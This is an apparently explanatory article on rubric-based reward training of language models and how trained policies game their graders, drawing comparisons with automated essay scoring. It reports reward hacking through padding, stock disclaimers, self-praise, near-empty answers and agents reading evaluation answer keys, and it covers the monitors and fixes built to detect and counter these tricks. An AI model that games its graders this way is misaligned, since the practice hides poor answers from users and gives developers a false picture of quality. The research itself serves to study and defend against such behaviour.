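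Developers can also write criteria for each question. A scoring guide that asks for "relevant reasons" leaves a lot to the grader, whereas a criterion such as "tells the patient not to combine these two drugs" is hard to satisfy with eloquence. In the setup that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, the grader marks each criterion as met or not met:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

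A rubric score is a weighted sum, like e-rater's, and it covers only what someone thought to list. An answer can meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous claim that none of them covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy's rubric score can rise while strong graders working without the rubric prefer the untrained model.

A third advantage is that training can penalise a policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The usual objective is

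average reward − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of (the answer's probability under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model). Examiners have no equivalent, because they cannot penalise candidates for writing unlike their former selves.

The penalty can be small compared with the gain from gaming. If a policy learns to give only a kind of answer that the starting model gave once in 1,000 times, the drift is log 1,000, or 6.9. With β at 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main training runs, the penalty is 0.35 of a point. If the nonsense gets a 6 and ordinary answers average 3.5, the policy gains 2.5 points before the penalty and 2.15 after it. The penalty is even smaller for a habit the starting model already had, such as mild padding.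 In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It limited the drift but did not improve true quality at a given amount of drift. They warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a chi-squared measure of drift, which increases much faster for behaviour that was initially rare. For the one-in-1,000 answers, it gives 999 instead of 6.9. They proved that a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a weaker penalty is enough when the proxy correlates better with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this by training the policy against a pessimistic estimate of the true reward, given that correlation. Agreement with raters is therefore of some use in training, because it helps determine how far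 a policy can safely drift. But developers have to measure that agreement on the starting model's own answers rather than on student essays.

Developers can also replace a grader during training, whereas a testing agency has to keep scores comparable from year to year. Gao and colleagues calculated that, for the same total drift, dividing training into k rounds with a newly trained reward model for each would add true quality in proportion to log k. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The calculation rests on simplifying assumptions, and the extra rounds do not reduce the loss from noise. It also assumes fresh judgements on the policy's latest answers, which are expensive to collect from people.

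### Examination safeguards and their counterparts in training

People cannot read 256,000 answers, but a stronger model can re-grade some of them. *Rubric Dropout* describes running such a check every 20 training steps, with a grader from another model family and questions unlike those used in training. A widening gap between the two graders' scores suggests that the policy is learning the training grader's preferences, while a constant gap may only mean that one grader is more lenient. This check is weaker than the GRE's because the second score does not correct the reward, and developers must decide whether to stop training. The stronger grader may also share some of the first one's biases, just as human raters and e-rater could both favor longer essays.

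**Advisory flags.** Developers can screen out off-topic, repetitive or overlong answers before grading, as Hao says automated essay scorers typically do. But a gradual change in style may not be noticeable in any single answer. Wang and colleagues therefore built a detector, a language model with analysis tools, that compares answers from early and late in a run. They tested it on six runs in which a policy had learned to exploit a bias they had planted in the grader. The better version of the detector dated the start of the hacking within the expected range in four runs and missed the range by five and six steps in the other two. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test did not measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

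The counterpart of the supervised examination room is a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a policy can reach. It matters most for agents, models that can use tools. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early tests, run without a sandbox, in which agents had access to files from earlier evaluations and read the answer key. A length limit can stand in for the examination's time limit, although a policy can fill the allowed space more easily than a candidate can.

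The similarity software that ETS uses on GRE essays would be harder to apply to a policy, because one model's answers tend to resemble each other. Zhong and colleagues found that most of their models' essays on a given prompt were more alike than students' essays. Developers would do better to look for sentences that recur in answers to unrelated questions, as shell language does. They can also vary the rubric. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method in *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random set of criteria at each training step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. This should make it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to one list of criteria, but would probably help less against a bias that affects the grader's judgement of every criterion.

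Developers of rubric graders can easily copy the practice of validating on separate essays, and it matters even before training starts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a grader whose instructions the developers had adjusted until it exactly matched human labels in 80% of a small set of cases. On the full set, it matched only 51.9%. During training, a separate set of answers collected beforehand also goes out of date as the policy changes, so human raters would have to mark new samples throughout the run.

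In 2001, after it had begun using e-rater on the GMAT, ETS invited experts to write essays that would fool the program. *RubricArmor* describes a similar step before training, in which adversarial answers expose defects in a rubric so that developers can repair them. Such answers are much cheaper to produce than essays from invited experts. The repairs cover only the weaknesses that these answers reveal, and a policy may find others.

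Powers and colleagues noted that few studies of automated essay scoring had looked beyond agreement with raters, and comparing GRE scores with students' coursework was slow. Developers can get evidence from outside the test more easily, because they can run any number of other tests on a policy at any stage of training. But many of those tests also use a language model as the grader. Wang and colleagues found that some policies that had exploited a biased grader lost little on a general test of this kind, perhaps because its grader also gave high scores to the same tricks.

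## What happened when rubric graders were used as training rewards

In 2026, several research groups trained language models with rubric scores as rewards and had stronger models check the answers as training went on. The answers usually improved at first. When the training grader was a weaker model, the stronger models' scores then levelled off or fell while the training grader's scores kept rising.

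### One training step

Most of these experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that compares a policy's answers to the same question with one another. At each step the policy receives a batch of questions and writes several answers to each, often 16, without seeing the rubric. The grader receives the question, the answer and the list of criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The training software combines the marks into the same weighted share as before, but also gives credit for undesirable criteria that the answer avoids:

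reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ total weight

It then calculates each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average for that question:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

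Suppose someone with a stomach ulcer asks about taking ibuprofen for a headache. The rubric gives 4 points for warning that ibuprofen can make an ulcer bleed, 3 for suggesting paracetamol, 2 for avoiding a wrong dose, and 1 for advising a doctor's visit if the headaches continue. The policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Desirable criteria met | Wrong dose? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
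| A | Warning, paracetamol | No | 0.9 | +1.09 |
| B | Warning | No | 0.6 | −0.22 |
| C | Doctor | No | 0.3 | −1.53 |
| D | All three | Yes | 0.8 | +0.65 |

The update makes answer D more likely despite its wrong dose, because D gains more points for what it includes than it loses for the error. A grader's mistake on one answer also affects the others. If the grader wrongly credits C with the warning, C's reward rises to 0.7, and B now has the lowest advantage of the four, −1.34, although B's marks have not changed.

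One training run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* involved about a million graded answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, went through 12,519 medical questions five times, with 16 answers per question each time.

### How closely the graders matched experts

Developers usually validate a rubric grader much as ETS validated e-rater, by having people and the software mark the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had experts mark answers to 100 medical and 100 science questions on about 3,200 criteria in each field. They compared the experts' marks with those of two OpenAI models that they later used as graders in training: the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B.

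The researchers measured agreement using macro-F1. For "met" marks, F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" marks that are right with the share of the experts' "met" marks that the grader reproduces. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", and a perfect score is 100. The researchers also compared both graders with the majority verdict of three leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

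| | GPT-4o-mini: medical | GPT-4o-mini: science | GPT-OSS-120B: medical | GPT-OSS-120B: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 against experts | 76.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Same mark as the panel | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Credit that the panel refused | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| No credit where the panel gave it | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

Measured against the experts' marks, the two graders were only about four to six points apart, and the three panel models scored within about a point of GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who saw only those figures might reasonably have chosen the cheaper grader. But on science questions, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit more than four times as often as it withheld deserved credit, and a policy can learn to write answers that get undeserved credit. In addition, the answers the experts marked came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the policy's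 writing might differ a good deal from theirs, especially late in training.

### Credit for criteria that answers did not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, in a separate run for each grader in each field. Every 25 training steps, the panel re-marked Qwen's answers to 300 test questions, counting a criterion as met only if all three panel models agreed. The panel used the same rubrics as the training grader, so any gap between their scores came from the graders, not the rubrics.

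With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the panel's average score for medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The training score kept rising until the end of training or very near it. In science, the panel's score rose only from 0.30 to 0.35.

To find out what the policy was learning, the researchers looked at criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. They calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% at the first measurement to 65%. In science it rose from 63% to 75%.

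The share might rise somewhat even without gaming, because a policy that has learned the easy criteria has fewer real improvements left to make, and mistakes then make up more of its new gains. But in the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With GPT-4o-mini grading, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points in medical runs using larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, though these policies earned higher scores from the panel.

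The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. In the ibuprofen example, this last type would include crediting a warning about ulcers that never mentions bleeding, or a general remark that painkillers have risks. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, in nearly the same proportions. A policy could still exploit the mistakes GPT-OSS-120B made.

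*Rubric Dropout* found a similar pattern. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent check. On a difficult set of medical questions, the scores from both graders rose until about training step 240. GPT-4o-mini's score then climbed to 72% while Claude's fell, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points.

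The next table compares these runs with another test by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 graded their medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The untrained model scored 21.4%.

| Test | Training grader | Best independent score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4o-mini | 29.3% at step 200 | 27.7% at step 450 |
| HealthBench | GPT-OSS-120B | 31.9% at step 350 | 31.6% at step 450 |
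| HealthBench-Hard | GPT-4o-mini | 31.2% around step 240 | 28.2% on average over steps 400–600 |
| ResearchQA (science) | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% around step 200 | About 46% at step 600 |

The first two rows share the same policy, questions and training settings, so the difference in graders probably explains the different outcomes, though each condition had only one run. The decline in the first row is fairly small. Mahmoud and colleagues wrote that the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but based on their own scores it lost about a fifth.

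### Rubrics that left out what mattered

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained using the stronger grader. The panel judged 500 pairs of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Both methods produced a winner on 432 questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of these when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 82% when it did not.

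The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7, without the rubric. The researchers repeated this on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical test: untrained | Medical test: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
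| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Only completeness improved clearly, probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90% of the weight. Criteria that required an answer to be free of errors or unwanted content had less than 9%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

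The policy accordingly went from satisfying 28% of the first kind of criterion to 42%, while its score on the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Length was not in the rubric, but a longer answer has room for more of the listed facts. Answers also contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall, since satisfying more criteria was not associated with a higher error rate per claim.

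The panel's verdict without the rubric is also weakened by the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it disfavors the kind of answer the policy had learned to write. People might have judged the extra detail more kindly, but the study did not have people compare the two models. Still, all three judges agreed on the direction of every large change.

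Rubrics can also reward wrong answers. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the evidence included no trials of preventing infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", which wrongly treats the lack of trials as proof that the drug has no effect. An answer giving this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that nobody could derive the figure scored 36.

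Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 such tasks, and had another model write answers to exploit the rubrics. Unsupported answers scored at least as well as honest ones on 8% of the tasks for the best rubric writer and 26% for the worst. These rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is unsupported. For one set of 45 rubrics, chosen from the hardest tasks, three different models in that role gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. The researchers did not train a policy on the rubrics, so the rates do not show how often training would lead to such answers.

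### Planted preferences, self-praise and near-empty answers

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a grader's preferences a policy has exploited. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding known preferences to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with a larger Qwen model as the grader, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second copy of the grader detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, kindly closing phrases and self-praise. They used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

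They tried all four features on a medical task and on a task that tests whether answers follow detailed instructions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers marked the start of exploitation as the step where the bonus had created a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

| Task | Feature with a bonus | Exploitation began at step | Test score after training |
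|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | (untrained model) | | 31.7 |
| Instructions | None | | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | (untrained model) | | 42.8 |
| Medical | None | | 47.4 |
| Medical | Kindly closing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

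All six policies trained with a bonus ended up worse than the one trained without it, and four ended up worse than the untrained model. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. In the first 60 steps, answers containing it were less likely than others to be good, so rewarding good answers discouraged it. The features that appeared early were about as common in good answers as in bad ones. The evidence is tentative, with only six runs, but policies may learn a trick sooner when it does not conflict with doing the task well.

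How fast a trick spreads once discovered seems to depend on how easily the policy can perform it. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time but the required format only 66% of the time. During training, the format trick spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspected that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the two runs with no exploitation.

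These experiments show how a policy responds to a biased grader, but not how often real graders have such biases. At least the self-praise bias occurs without anyone planting it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a run in which answers included claims that they were correct, and the grader gave credit for those claims. When the researchers told the grader to ignore them and to quote the passage that satisfied each criterion, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Stricter instructions would probably lower the scores of honest answers too, so false claims may not account for the whole drop. At one checkpoint, all eight answers received full marks on 41% of the questions, so the rubric provided no training signal on those questions.

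A grader can even credit an answer with almost nothing in it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, describes a training run in which a language model graded each answer by comparing it with a correct reference answer. The trained model's answers shrank to opening phrases such as "Thought process:", with no solution, and the grader still marked them correct. This led the researchers to test other models as graders, and they found that even a lone colon could be marked correct. The grader in that run had no rubric, but its mistake is similar to crediting a criterion that the answer only seems about to meet.

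### The exploits beside those of essay scoring

Some of these tricks closely resemble ones from essay scoring, while others would have had no effect on e-rater.

| What the grader rewarded | Source | Counterpart in essay scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers that mention more facts | Mahmoud and colleagues | Padding, which raised e-rater's organisation and development scores |
| Repeated headings and placeholder lists | *Rubric Dropout* | Shell passages on the GRE and templates on Pearson's English test |
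| Standard safety disclaimers | Mahmoud and colleagues | The memorised sentence about being respectful in Walsh and Ivan's test |
| A mention of the right topic without the required claim | Mahmoud and colleagues | Lists of keywords in Edgenuity |
| Particular words (planted) | Wang and colleagues | Rare words such as "myriad" and "plethora" |
| An unsupported figure (no training) | Qin and colleagues | Perelman's invented facts about teaching assistants |
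| Near-empty answers | Zhao and colleagues | Random letters in short-answer scoring; none for e-rater |
| Part of a criterion that requires several things | Mahmoud and colleagues | None |
| Self-praise and claims of correctness | Wang and colleagues; *OPD Before RL* | None |
| Kindly closing phrases (planted) | Wang and colleagues | None |

E-rater did not check requirements one by one, so it could not give credit for half of one. Self-praise would have helped only by making the essay a few words longer, because e-rater could not understand what it claimed. A language model responds to such claims, so the ability that lets it judge an argument also lets an answer influence it. The closest case in essay marking is the hidden instruction to award the highest score, which also works only on a language model.

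The padding is worse in one respect than anything in the GRE studies. Late in the science run without dropout, all the policy's answers ran to the maximum length, whereas ETS could expect most candidates to stop when they had nothing more to say.

### When rubric rewards improved the answers

Training on rubrics has also produced real gains. In the HealthBench test by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with the stronger grader improved from 21.4% to 31.6%, and even the policy that had exploited GPT-4o-mini finished at 27.7%. In the runs by Wang and colleagues without a planted bonus, scores rose by 4.6 points on the medical test and 1.6 on the instruction test, but fell slightly on a general writing test.

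HealthBench is an imperfect check on a rubric reward because it also scores answers with a rubric. The doctors who wrote its criteria gave 76% of the weight to things an answer should contain, so it has some of the training rubrics' bias toward full answers. When the panel compared HealthBench answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions that had a clear winner by both methods.

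Tests that don't use a rubric therefore provide better evidence. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on rubrics that another model had written for 2,000 real user requests. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, using GPT-4.1 to compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The scores shown here are statistically corrected for length, so a model should gain little by writing more.

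| Policy | Untrained | Ordinary rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

Ordinary rubrics slightly improved all three policies. The judge was a language model and could share preferences with the training grader, which appears to have been a smaller model from the same family.

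According to Qin and colleagues, the 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards* reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. An answer cannot earn marks on GPQA-Diamond by looking thorough, because the questions are multiple choice. The paper compared its results with those of policies whose grader gave a single overall rating, so part of the gain came from replacing that rating with separate criteria.

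The gains and the failures are compatible because most of the damage came late in training or from a weak grader. Developers who stop training at the right moment can keep much of the improvement.

### Stopping earlier, dropping criteria and repairing rubrics

The training score keeps rising, so it cannot show when the score from a panel of leading models peaks, and running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a substitute that needs no model other than the policy. They had the policy write ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the difference tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it stopped shrinking at roughly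 the time the panel's score peaked. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, choosing a checkpoint this way lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training score.

That experiment also showed that much of the difficulty lies in guessing the criteria. The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when its instructions included the rubric, about twice the best score that training achieved without the rubric.

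Rubric dropout, which randomly removes criteria at each step, slows the decline. *Rubric Dropout* reports that removing about half of the criteria raised Qwen3-8B's average independent score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The training score hardly changed. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than no dropout, and removing half did not improve the medical score of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. The best scores during training were nearly the same with and without dropout. On science questions, the run without dropout had reached 67.5% by about step 200, so stopping there would have been far better than continuing to step 600 with dropout. The method is therefore most useful to developers who don't know when to stop training. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences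 could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues repair the rubric before training begins. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. The model then confirms the defect and rewrites the rubric to catch it, repeating the process for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for the originals, with hardly any increase in the number of criteria. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also scored 0.7 to 6.2 points higher on AlpacaEval than those trained on ordinary rubrics. Yang and colleagues called this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking, because they measured the finished policies and did not track a gap between training and independent scores. The method also depends on how reliably the model confirms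 defects, since a mistake can add a bad criterion to the rubric.
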